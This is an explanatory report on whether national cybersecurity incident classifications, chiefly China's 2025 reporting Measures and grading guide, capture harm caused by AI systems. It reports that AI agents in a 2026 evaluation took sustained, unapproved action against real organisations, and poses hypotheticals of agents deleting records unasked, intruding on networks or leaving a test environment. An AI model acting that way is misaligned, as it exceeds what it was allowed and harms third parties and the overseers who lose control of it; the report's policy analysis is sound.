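# Do cybersecurity incident severity classifications cover harms caused by AI systems?

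## What does a severity classification decide, and how can AI enter an incident?

A severity classification is an official scale that ranks cybersecurity incidents by the harm they do or threaten, and attaches duties to each rank. Most governments had crisis procedures for floods, wildfires and epidemics before they wrote any for cyber incidents. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's handbook for officials, *National Cyber Incident Classification* (2025), reports that 35 of the organization's 57 participating states have or plan a national classification system, and that most existing systems date from after 2015.

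These rules were written mainly for computer intrusions and for failures of equipment or staff, and few of them mention artificial intelligence. An AI system that does damage through its own actions fits neither category well. Whether a given scale covers it depends on how the rule defines an incident, whom it binds, and what it measures.

### What the rank decides

Governments use a severity scale first of all to decide when to step in. Companies and their contractors handle most incidents themselves, but severe ones need a government to coordinate the response and sometimes help with the technical work. The OSCE notes that a state that defines national-level incidents in advance can also name the responsible agency and pre-approve certain actions for each level, so that officials know immediately who may act and how.

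*Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023), by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets out Britain's six categories. Ministers and the government's crisis committee get involved in a category 1 incident, a "national cyber emergency". The NCSC leads the response to categories 2 and 3. Local police handle category 6, the lowest, which covers an attack on one person or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation.

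A severity grade can also trigger reporting deadlines. Under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), the bloc's main cybersecurity law for essential services, an organisation that suffers a "significant" incident must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, more information within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The EU's previous directive set no fixed deadline. China ties reporting duties to a four-tier scale, which the next section covers. The United States has moved more slowly. Congress passed CIRCIA, a reporting law for critical infrastructure, in 2022, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

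Setting reporting thresholds takes judgement. The OSCE warns that if they are too high, so few cases come through that operators and senior officials lose their commitment to the system, and if they are too low, analysts receive more reports than they can handle. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting to public policy purposes. The choice of purpose matters a good deal for AI because it affects the value of reporting near misses, meaning events that could have done reportable harm but did not. Near misses are of little use to an agency that wants to send help to victims, but an agency that wants early notice of a dangerous pattern in a widely used AI model would probably value them most of all.

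### Type, severity and the duty to report

It is easy to confuse an incident's severity with its type, or with the question of whether anyone has to report it.

An incident's type describes what happened, such as a ransomware infection or a flood of traffic that knocks out a website, while its severity describes how bad it was. New Zealand's NCSC put two technically very different incidents in C2, the second-highest of its six categories: the 2020 denial-of-service attack on the New Zealand Stock Exchange and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Waikato District Health Board. States differ in what they count towards severity. In the survey behind *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, they most often named the scale of the effects, followed by the institution or sector hit, but some also looked at the capabilities the attacker used.

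Neither property determines who must report an incident to whom. Scottish public bodies leave the grading to the NCSC and the police, whose categories don't specify which incidents Scottish ministers expect to be told about. The Scottish Government therefore wrote a separate definition of a "notifiable" incident into its *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure*. Under the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* of CISA, the US national cybersecurity agency, a federal government body receives a risk rating within an hour of reporting an incident, so the rating cannot be what triggers the report.

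The two can also differ because organizations have different priorities. In an example from the OSCE, a small internet provider would consider a broken cable that cuts off 1,000 customers important, but a national cybersecurity centre would not. The provider might consider 500 machines infected with malicious software a minor problem, while information about them could be crucial to the national centre.

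### Four tests before anyone has to report

For a legal duty to report to arise, an event generally has to pass four tests:

1. It fits the legal definition of an incident.
2. It happened to, or through, someone with a duty to report.
3. It meets a threshold, which may be a number or a description.
4. The party with the duty knows about it.

An event that fails any one of them produces no mandatory report, however serious the harm.

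The EU directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on networks and information systems. Suppose a large hospital lets an AI system tidy its file storage, and the system deletes the appointment records without being told to. The deletion counts as an incident, whatever caused it. Dangerous advice from a medical chatbot to a patient probably doesn't count, because the hospital's data and services remain intact.

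*Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022), from Springlex's online edition of the law, requires "essential and important entities" to report incidents that have a significant impact on the services they provide. The hospital is such an entity. The company that built the AI system does not have to report the hospital's outage under this article unless the event also disrupts a regulated service of its own. This is true even if the company's logs are the best record of what went wrong.

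The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the wording of the threshold in *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*. An incident is significant if it causes, or "is capable of" causing, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the entity, or considerable damage to other people. A hospital that restored its records from a backup within minutes might therefore still have to report the incident.

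Harm spread across many organisations is harder to catch. If the same faulty system deleted a few records at each of a thousand clinics, perhaps no clinic would reach the threshold, though the total might alarm a health ministry. The OSCE sees a similar problem in low-level malicious activity, where no single case meets a national threshold but the cases together can. It suggests opening reporting channels to smaller organisations and the public.

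The 24 hours start when the entity becomes aware of the significant incident. Hospital staff might blame the missing records on an ordinary software bug, or not notice for weeks that they are gone. With AI, the party that knows about the problem may also not be the one that has to report it. A developer may see in its own logs that its system did something it should not have done, while the organisation that would have to report sees nothing.

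Later sections apply the same four tests to China's rules, to the scales of other countries and to the newer laws on AI.

### Frontier models and agents

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. On its own, a model produces text or other output in response to input. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to pursue a given goal. Developers usually build one by connecting a model to software tools and letting it work through many steps. The difference matters for incident rules because an agent can change or delete things itself, without a person having to act on a model's answers.

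Some AI agents are now very capable in cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. In April the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off for the December test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released version. The NCSC still responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according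 to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AI companies also grade their models, using terms that sound like incident ranks. OpenAI has a "Critical" cybersecurity level, which a model reaches if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that capability thresholds like this one are the most common kind in the industry's cyber risk policies. Companies use them to decide when to add safeguards. The thresholds don't measure harm that has happened, so a model can be "Critical" without having caused any incident, and a much weaker one can wipe a hospital's records.

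### AI as target, tool and cause

AI can be the target of an attack. An attacker might manipulate a model that an electricity company relies on, making the model give unsafe outputs or leak confidential data. The US Department of Energy describes a testbed, Mjölnir, on which utilities and equipment makers can measure how vulnerable a model is to such attacks. Existing rules cover these attacks fairly well, since there is a human attacker and the model is another computer system they have compromised.

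AI can also be a human attacker's tool, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing messages to victims. Here too, a person intends the harm. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study of how much text-based models can help in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The choice of tool may affect the severity grade in countries that count the attacker's capabilities, but under a rule based on effects, the same harm gets the same grade whether or not the attacker used AI.

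The remaining possibility is that an AI system causes the harm without a human instructing it to. During a routine cyber evaluation by the AI Security Institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute's testers had given the agents a task but had not asked for or approved this way of doing it. This was one of several intrusions by AI agents that came to light that year, and a later section examines how the rules treated them.

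Autonomy alone does not put an incident in this last group. For incident rules, the useful question is whether a person meant the harm, not how many steps the AI took alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes fully automated attacks as a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an independent operator. That is right in a technical sense, but a criminal who tells an agent to rob a company and leaves it to work alone has still used a tool. The models in the December test also worked without help, and they were doing what the testers wanted.

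Official discussions of AI and security often cover only the first two roles. For example, the "Security From AI" work at NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, is about the malicious use of AI.

Rules built around an attacker are hard to apply to harm that no person intended, partly because of their wording. The NCSC defines each of its six categories by "a cyber attack", and the lowest two also include early signs of "cyber activity". Someone grading the institute's incident would first have to decide whether an agent can carry out an attack that nobody ordered. That question does not arise under New Zealand's top category, which opens with "an incident causing severe disruption".

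The same question arises in incident reporting. The EU's early warning is due within 24 hours and must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". The answer would be easy if a person had done what the institute's agents did. When an agent does it, the conduct looks unlawful, but there may be no human offender, and it is unclear whether "malicious" can describe software that used forbidden means to pursue a permitted goal. A compliance officer could therefore defend either answer.

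AI agents also make it harder to predict how an incident will develop. The OSCE advises states to assess whether an incident will escalate to more important victims, spread to other organisations or recur, based on the attacker's motivations and characteristics. An AI agent has a developer, an operator and a set of instructions that investigators can examine, but it has no political or financial motive. The number of other organisations running the same model with similar permissions may be a better predictor of recurrence, but threat actor profiles don't include it.

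Existing rules can still cover harm caused by AI. The OSCE points out that many incidents have no attacker and come from human error or failing technology. A rule based only on effects can cover an agent's mistake as easily as a burst pipe in a server room, and the deletion of the hospital's records is close to that kind of accident. But an agent that breaks into another company's network behaves like an intruder, and responders who classify it as a malfunction could miss that it is still running.

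## What makes an incident "particularly major" in China?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. The Measures have 14 articles and an annex, the Cybersecurity Incident Grading Guide, which sorts incidents into four tiers, with "particularly major" as the highest.

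The duty to report predates the Measures and comes mainly from China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The Cybersecurity Law already required operators to report incidents "according to regulations". A CAC official said the Measures supply the specific requirements, in a press interview published by Huanqiu as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). The CAC opened a draft for comment on 8 December 2023, and the final text followed 21 months later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*.

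Under the Measures, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a software or hardware fault, or a natural disaster. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) points out that requiring a negative effect on the country, society or the economy narrows the definition. An intruder who gets into a company's network but does no harm to the public may not have caused an incident. The definition doesn't mention AI, and the next section discusses whether it covers an AI model's actions.

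The duty applies to "network operators", meaning those who own or manage networks or provide network services. This covers almost any business in China with its own computer network, including foreign companies.

### The thresholds of the top tier

The four tiers are particularly major (特别重大), major (重大), relatively large (较大) and general (一般), but English names vary. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a translation of the 14 articles, calls the top three "significantly critical", "critical" and "major", so its "critical" is the second tier.

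The grading guide defines each of the top three tiers with a general description and a list of indicators. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) includes a full English translation of the guide. Under the general description, an incident is particularly major if it paralyses important systems on a wide scale, or if the loss, theft or falsification of sensitive data poses a particularly serious threat to national security and social stability. The guide then lists eight indicators, any one of which "generally" puts an incident in the tier. According to a note at the end, "above" a number includes the number itself, so where English summaries say "more than 24 hours", the rule is 24 hours or more.

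Three indicators deal with disruption:

- The public website of a party or government body at provincial level or higher, or a key central news website, is unreachable for 24 hours.
- Critical information infrastructure stops working entirely for six hours, or loses its main functions for 24 hours. This is the legal term for networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or the public. The authorities notify the operators concerned.
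- The incident affects 50% of the population of one or more provinces, or disrupts daily life for 10 million people. The guide lists water, electricity, gas, oil, heating, transport, medical care and shopping.

Two more indicators deal with data. A leak of 100 million people's personal information qualifies. So does the leak, theft or falsification of "core" or "important" data, but only if it poses a particularly serious threat to national security and social stability, for which there is no numerical threshold. "Core" and "important" are legal categories for data that matter to national security or the economy.

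The sixth indicator applies when someone tampers with a provincial or national government website, a key central news website or a "super large" online platform, and illegal or harmful information then spreads on an extraordinary scale. The scale counts as extraordinary if the content stays on a homepage for six hours or on another page for 24 hours, if users share it 100,000 times on social media, if it gets 1 million views or clicks, or if a cyberspace or police authority at provincial level or higher declares the spread extraordinary. This indicator measures how many people saw the content, so an incident can qualify even if the technical damage is trivial.

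The seventh is a direct economic loss of 100 million yuan, roughly US$14 million. The guide doesn't define "direct", so it is unclear whether a ransom payment counts.

The eighth is a catch-all clause covering any other incident that poses a particularly serious threat to national security, social order, economic development and the public interest, or that has a particularly serious impact on them. An operator or official can therefore put an incident in the top tier even if it meets none of the numerical thresholds. The CAC official described these thresholds as a "limited enumeration", which suggests that the regulator did not mean the list to be complete.

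### The four tiers side by side

The table follows Morgan Lewis's translation, with one correction from Latham & Watkins. All figures are minimums.

| Indicator | Particularly major | Major | Relatively large | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official or key news website unreachable | 24 hours (provincial bodies and above; central news) | 6 hours (city-level bodies, enterprises and institutions and above; provincial news and above) | 2 hours (same sites as for major) | No figure |
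| Critical infrastructure down entirely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes | No figure |
| Critical infrastructure without its main functions | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes | No figure |
| People affected | 50% of one or more provinces, or 10 million | 50% of one or more cities, or 1 million | 30% of one or more cities, or 100,000 | No figure |
| Core or important data compromised | Particularly serious threat | Serious threat | Relatively serious threat (important data only) | No figure |
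| Personal information leaked | 100 million people | 10 million people | 1 million people | No figure |
| Illegal content on a homepage / another page | 6 hours / 24 hours | 2 hours / 12 hours | 30 minutes / 2 hours | No figure |
| Illegal content shared / viewed | 100,000 / 1 million times | 10,000 / 100,000 times | 1,000 / 10,000 times | No figure |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan | No figure |
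| Catch-all: threat or impact | Particularly serious | Serious | Relatively serious | "A certain" threat or impact |
| Operator must report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Morgan Lewis puts the threshold for a major incident at 10 million people affected, the same as for a particularly major one, while Latham & Watkins puts it at 1 million. The higher figure must be a slip, because an incident of that size would already be particularly major.

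The sources also differ on the third tier's infrastructure thresholds. JETRO's guide for Japanese companies, *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), gives 30 minutes for a full outage and two hours for the main functions, while both law firms give 10 and 30 minutes. An operator that plans for the shorter times is safe under either set of thresholds.

The percentage thresholds often make no difference because an outage reaches the fixed number of people first. In a province of more than 20 million people, an outage affects 10 million people before it affects half the population, so the percentage matters only in smaller provinces. In the third tier, 100,000 people is less than 30% of any city with more than about 333,000 inhabitants, and few Chinese cities at this administrative level are smaller than that.

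The grade of an infrastructure incident depends on how long the outage lasts. A complete outage is "relatively large" after 10 minutes, "major" after an hour and "particularly major" after six hours. The grade can therefore rise while staff are still working on the problem, and the operator often can't know the final grade when it first reports.

### What changed from the 2023 draft

Some English accounts of the Chinese rules still use numbers from the draft. The Chinese text of the draft's grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, put an incident in the top tier if it affected the work and life of 30% of a single province's population. Both law firms give 50% for the final version. The draft had a separate indicator for 10 million people losing water, electricity, gas, oil, heating or transport, and the final version added medical care and shopping to that list.

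The CAC also narrowed the top tier in two places. In the draft, a 24-hour outage at any key news website could qualify, but in the final version only outages at central ones can. The draft's indicator for illegal content covered government websites and online platforms of any size, while the final one requires a government body at provincial level or above, or a "super large" platform.

Most of the other top-tier thresholds stayed the same: six and 24 hours for infrastructure, 100 million people's personal information, 100 million yuan, and every figure for the spread of illegal content.

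The deadlines changed more. According to Cyber Daily's *Chinese internet authorities call for reporting of major security incidents* (2023), the draft gave operators one hour to make a first report. The final Measures keep that limit only for critical infrastructure.

### Which incidents operators must report, and how fast

An operator that learns of an incident must first grade it. Under Article 4, it must report any incident graded relatively large or above. Latham & Watkins advises that even general incidents are technically reportable within the same deadlines, but this is probably wrong. China Law Library's translation of Article 4 limits the duty to the top three tiers, and Morgan Lewis and JETRO both read it that way. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a Chinese law firm's guide, also describes the duty as applying to incidents that reach "certain thresholds".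 The official reporting form has a box for general incidents, so an operator can presumably report one voluntarily.

The reporting deadline depends on who the operator is. For incidents in the top two tiers, the authority that receives the report must pass it on to the national authorities.

| Operator | First report | Onward report, if major or particularly major | Longest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
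| Critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the sector's regulator and the police | 30 minutes, to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 1.5 hours |
| Central party and government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours, to their own department's cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the CAC | 3 hours |
| All other network operators | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the CAC | 5 hours |

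The CAC expects operators to report before these deadlines if they can. Latham & Watkins thinks the reporting period probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, and China Law Library's translation of Article 4 supports that.

The CAC official's account makes clear that the 30-minute deadline applies to the sector regulator after it has received the report. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* wrongly says that the operator's own deadline shrinks to 30 minutes for the most serious events, and JETRO's table gives the same impression.

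Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police and follow any additional rules for their industry. Some industries have their own severity scales. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology uses the same four tier names in its emergency plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. A grading scheme for banks and insurers, *数据安全事件分级*, classifies any leak of core data as particularly major, even if it doesn't threaten national security. The CAC's scheme is less strict on this point, so the same incident at a bank could receive two different grades. A later section covers China's separate guide for generative AI services.

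The Measures deal with harm that has already happened. Latham & Watkins points to the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, for dangers that have not yet caused harm. Companies have 24 hours under these regulations to report security defects and similar risks in network products or services when these defects or risks threaten national security or the public interest.

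### What goes into the report

The first report covers the organisation and the affected systems, when and where the incident happened, its type and tier, the harm so far, and what the operator has done about it. It also covers the likely cause, how the incident may develop, leads for tracing an attacker, planned next steps and any request for help. In a ransomware case the operator must add the amount demanded, the payment method and the date.

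Four hours is often too short to find a cause. An operator that can't yet judge the cause, impact or likely course of an incident may send the basic facts first and the rest later. The deadline for the rest is unclear because the sources differ. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, JETRO gives 72, and Latham & Watkins gives only "promptly". A note on JETRO's copy of the official form also gives 72 hours. Operators must report significant new developments immediately.

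After the operator finishes handling the incident, it has 30 days to submit a final report. The report covers the cause, the response, the damage, who was responsible, what the operator has fixed and what it learned.

The type of incident comes from a national standard, GB/T 20986-2023, which, according to its title, gives guidelines for both classifying and grading cybersecurity incidents. The CAC referred to the standard when drafting the annex. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so operators' legal duties depend on the annex, not the standard. JETRO advises operators to use the standard to choose the type they report. The official form has nine boxes, including malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, equipment failure, breaches of operating rules and force majeure. As in New Zealand's scale, the type has little effect on the tier.

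Operators must also use contracts or similar means to require their security and maintenance suppliers to tell them promptly about any incidents they discover. The public can report incidents too, through a hotline (12387), a website, WeChat, email or fax.

### Penalties and leniency

The Measures leave the size of fines to other laws, but they require heavier penalties if serious harm results from an operator reporting an incident late, leaving things out, lying about it or concealing it. Both the operator and the individuals responsible face penalties.

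According to JETRO, an amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed the authorities since 1 January 2026 to fine an operator for any breach of its basic security duties, which include incident reporting. Previously, they could fine an operator only if it refused to correct the problem or its failure caused harm. If the breach has serious consequences, such as a large data leak or the partial loss of critical infrastructure, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual.

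Under Article 11 of the Measures, the authorities may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable protective measures, followed its emergency plan, effectively limited the harm and reported on time. The operator must have done all four, so a company with weak security can't rely on this article even if it reports within the hour, and might be tempted not to report. It may still get leniency because the amended Cybersecurity Law also applies the general rules on administrative penalties, which favour those who admit a violation before the authorities know of it.

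A loss of 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) is enough for an incident to reach the reporting threshold, even if no data leaks. A factory that has to stop production for a few days could lose that much. JETRO expects few Japanese companies in China to have a reportable incident because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information, but that may be too optimistic.

### A ransomware attack, from discovery to deadline

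Suppose criminals use ransomware to encrypt the booking and payment systems of a chain of private clinics, which the authorities have not designated as critical infrastructure. The attack happens at 02:10 on 1 June, and a technician finds the ransom note at 07:30. The logs show that the criminals also copied the records of 1.4 million patients.

This is an incident under the Measures because an attack has damaged systems and data and patients can't get appointments. The clinics own the network, so they must grade the incident. About 60,000 patients have lost appointments, fewer than the 100,000 needed for the third tier, "relatively large", and the estimated loss of 3 million yuan is also too low. But the leak affects between 1 million and 10 million people, which puts the incident in that tier.

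The clinics have until 11:30 to report the attack, including the ransom demand, to the provincial cyberspace office. They must also notify the police. The provincial office has no one-hour deadline to inform the CAC, because the incident is below the top two tiers. If the clinics finish dealing with the attack on 20 June, their final report is due by 20 July.

If the criminals had encrypted the records without copying them, there would have been no leak to count, and the incident might have been classified as general, so the clinics would not have had to report it. If the losses later grew to 20 million yuan, the incident would become major. The clinics would have to update their report immediately, and the provincial office would then have an hour to tell the CAC.

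The result is very different if the attack completely shuts down a hospital network that the authorities have designated as critical infrastructure. The hospitals must report to their sector regulator and the police by 08:30. By then the network has been down for more than six hours, so the incident is already particularly major. The regulator must inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security by 09:00 at the latest.

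## Do China's thresholds reach harm from an AI model the rules never name?

The Measures never mention AI, but they grade harm to networks and data whatever caused it. The clinics in the ransomware example would therefore have had the same four hours to report if an AI agent had copied their patients' records to a public server by mistake. The Measures do not cover incidents that hurt people without harming networks or data, however many people are hurt.

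This reading is an inference from the text of the Measures. The CAC official who explained them to the press did not mention AI in the answers Huanqiu published, and there appears to be no official interpretation of how they apply to AI.

### An open list of causes, a closed list of things harmed

Article 12 of the Measures defines an incident using a list of causes that ends with the character 等, roughly "and others". CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) translates this as "or other causes", and China Law Library uses "includes, but is not limited to". In Chinese, 等 can also follow a complete list, but both translations treat this list as open, so the definition does not exclude incidents caused by AI just because the list leaves AI out.

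Most accidents with agents would fit a listed cause anyway. If a hospital's agent deletes appointment records, the cause could be a software defect, or a human factor if an administrator gave the agent too much access. An agent's break-in to another company's network would fit "attack". The Chinese phrase, 网络遭受攻击 ("the network suffers an attack"), describes what happens to the network and does not require the attacker to be a person or to intend harm, so it largely avoids the difficulty with Britain's categories.

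In *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (Economic Daily, 2026), Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, argues that AI agents extend the risk from "technical failure" to a loss of control over decisions. The distinction probably doesn't matter under Article 12, because a loss of control that isn't a software defect can still be one of the "other" causes.

The final definition is also wider than the draft. The consultancy Protiviti's *《网络安全事件报告管理办法（征求意见稿）》* (2024) gives the draft wording, which listed only human causes, software or hardware faults and natural disasters before its own 等 ("etc."). The final version added attacks and vulnerabilities. It also added "business applications" to the things an incident can harm, which helps the definition cover harm from AI. For example, an agent with valid credentials could disrupt a hotel chain's booking application by cancelling every booking,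 without damaging any machine.

The list of things harmed has no 等 ("and so on") after it, so it covers only networks, information systems, and the data and business applications in them. It doesn't include people's health, factory machines or financial markets. Harm to these can raise an incident's grade, but only if a network, system, data or application was also harmed.

The event must also have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. CMS concludes that personal problems such as online fraud are outside mandatory reporting, so an AI system that tricks one person out of their savings is presumably excluded too. Some sector rules are wider. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents also counts harm to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, though it still requires something to have happened to data. A manufacturer whose AI agent destroys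 one customer's data might therefore have an incident under the plan but not under the Measures.

China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The most notable amendments concern state support for AI, including the security of AI programs themselves, according to the introduction to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. JETRO describes the new Article 20 as a statement of principle that places no direct legal obligation on companies. The article therefore doesn't change who has to report an incident, or when.

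Nearly all the indicators in the grading guide also apply regardless of the cause. The exception is the indicator for illegal content, which in JETRO's summary applies only if someone has attacked or tampered with the website or platform. If a chatbot on a very large platform produced illegal text unprompted and a million people viewed it, the views would be enough for the top tier, but the indicator wouldn't apply because nobody had tampered with anything. The indicator probably would apply if an agent rewrote a provincial government's homepage without permission.

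### Who would have to report

Article 4 requires network operators to grade an incident when they become aware of it. The translated wording doesn't expressly limit this to incidents on the operator's own network. Under a literal reading, a developer that learned its agent had broken into a hospital's network would have to report the hospital's incident.

The rule probably requires a report from the operator of the harmed network, not from every operator that knows about the incident. CMS and Huld (2025), in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, both describe the duty as covering incidents that involve the operator's own company. Article 5, which requires contractors to notify their clients, supports this reading. Nearly all of those contractors run their own networks, so if every operator had to report every incident it knew about, they would already have to report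 to the authorities themselves.

A developer that offers a chatbot or an agent online in China is also a network operator, since it provides a network service. It has its own incident when the harm affects systems, data or applications that it runs. Suppose four online shops use the same customer service agent, which exposes the records of 300,000 different customers at each shop. If the shops run the agent on their own servers, there are four incidents, each well below the threshold of 1 million people for "relatively large", and none of the 14 articles requires anyone to add them up. If the developer hosts the agent and the records leak from its servers, the developer has a single incident affecting 1.2 million people and must report it within four hours.

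The rules are less clear when an agent runs on the developer's servers but does its damage elsewhere, because the text allows two arguments. The developer could say that its own network is unharmed. A regulator could reply that the agent compromised the developer's system by getting around the developer's access controls, and that the damage elsewhere is the negative effect on society.

The duty on contractors helps only a little. CMS stresses that the company hiring a contractor keeps the main duty to report, while the contractor only has to tell the company and help with the report. According to Mayer Brown, the rule covers vendors of cybersecurity, system operation and maintenance services. That would include a developer whose agent patches a client's servers, but probably not one that only sells access to a general-purpose model that the client's staff connect to the servers. Because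 the duty comes from a contract, a contractor that doesn't tell the company has broken the contract but perhaps not the Measures. Mayer Brown advises companies to write deadlines, escalation procedures and audit rights into these contracts.

A developer that is slow to tell the operator about an incident can delay the official report by days. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) confirms that the operator's reporting period starts only when the operator learns of the incident. If a developer notices on Monday that its agent has copied a client's files, and tells the client on Thursday, the client's four-hour reporting period seems to start on Thursday.

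The developer could report the incident voluntarily, since Article 6 encourages organisations and individuals to do so. It might hesitate, though. Huld warns that a report can lead to an investigation of a company's wider compliance with data law, and gives the fashion house Dior as an example.

Foreign developers are in the same position as Chinese ones if they run networks or provide online services in China. A developer that does neither has no duty under the Measures, even if its agent breaks into a Chinese network from abroad, though the Chinese victim must report. A foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also has no duty when a Chinese company runs the model on its own machines, because that company is the operator. The developer may never hear that anything went wrong.

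China can still punish developers that don't have to report an incident. Under Article 77 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the authorities can pursue foreign organisations and individuals that endanger China's cybersecurity, and can freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. JETRO notes that under the old version, the authorities could act only if critical information infrastructure was harmed and the consequences were serious. The Network Data Security Management Regulations also create liability for data processing abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. Within China, the amended law raised the maximum fines for providers of insecure network products and services, which could well include a hosted AI model. These provisions all concern liability, so they don't give the authorities early notice of an incident.

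### Five hypothetical cases

None of the following events has happened. The results assume that the operator knows about the event and that no stricter sector rule applies.

| Hypothetical case | Grade, or the test it fails | Report due under the Measures |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cuts off electricity to 12 million people | Particularly major | By the grid company, within 1 hour, to its sector regulator and the police |
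| An agent leaks the personal records of 300,000 people | General; fails the threshold test | None |
| A chatbot's medical advice leads to 40 deaths | Fails the definition: no harm to a network, system, data or application | None |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen that infects 20,000 people | Fails the definition for the same reason | None |
| An agent leaves its test environment for nine hours and does no damage | Fails the definition: no harm | None |

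In a hypothetical case, a grid company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. At 14:00 the agent disconnects several cities, and the control room notices at once. More than 10 million people have no electricity, so the incident immediately qualifies as "particularly major". If the authorities have designated the grid as critical information infrastructure, as seems likely, the company must report the incident by 15:00. The regulator then has at most 30 minutes to inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. The grade and deadlines would be the same if an outsider's agent had broken in and cut the power.

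The term "business applications" seems broad enough to cover a control system that runs smoothly while cutting the power it exists to keep on. A lawyer for the company might object that the system wasn't harmed, because it carried out the agent's commands perfectly, but relying on that argument to justify not reporting a blackout would be risky.

The company would have trouble describing the cause on the official form, because JETRO's copy has no box for AI. The company could reasonably tick equipment failure, a breach of operating rules, "abnormal incident" or "other incident", or cyberattack if the agent came from outside. Several companies with the same faulty agent could tick different boxes, which would make the pattern harder for the CAC to see.

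An online shop's AI agent posts a customer file on a public page. The leak harms data, so it probably counts as an incident, but it affects less than a third of the number of people needed for the "relatively large" tier, the lowest tier that must be reported.

The grade could easily rise. The shop would reach the 5 million yuan threshold if the leak caused a direct loss of about 17 yuan (a little over US$2) per person. The contents of the file could also raise the grade. Mayer Brown reads the guide as putting any leak of "important data" in at least the third tier automatically, and any loss of "core data" in at least the second. The indicators in the other guides also require a threat to national security or social stability, so Mayer Brown's reading is probably too broad, but a cautious shop might follow it anyway.

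The shop also has a separate duty under Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies however few people are affected. It must act immediately to limit the damage, and notify the authorities and the customers. The notice must explain what leaked and why, what harm could follow and how customers can protect themselves. The shop need not notify customers if it has effectively prevented any harm, unless the authorities decide otherwise. According to Huld, the maximum fine for severe violations of this law is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, well above the Cybersecurity Law's 10 million. The authorities would therefore learn of the leak through a privacy notification, which has no severity grade.

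If a health chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a common medicine and 40 people died, the cause could be a software defect, and the effect on society would plainly be negative. But the company's servers, files and application would still work as before.

Under Article 12, a software defect is a cause and harm to an application is its result, so a defect that only hurts people outside the system doesn't seem to be enough. Counting the chatbot itself as a business application, and its bad advice as harm to that application, would stretch the text a long way. Every wrong answer from a chatbot would then meet this part of the definition.

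Suppose a model gives someone the help they need to make a dangerous pathogen, and 20,000 people fall ill. The guide describes its top tier in terms of serious threats to national security and social order, and few events could threaten them more. But this isn't a cybersecurity incident, because neither the model's operator nor anyone else has suffered harm to their systems or data, so the Measures don't require the operator to report it as one. Article 4 also requires operators to report suspected crimes to the police, but that sentence is part of the procedure for cybersecurity incidents and probably doesn't apply on its own. Other laws may well require the company to go to the police or the health authorities.

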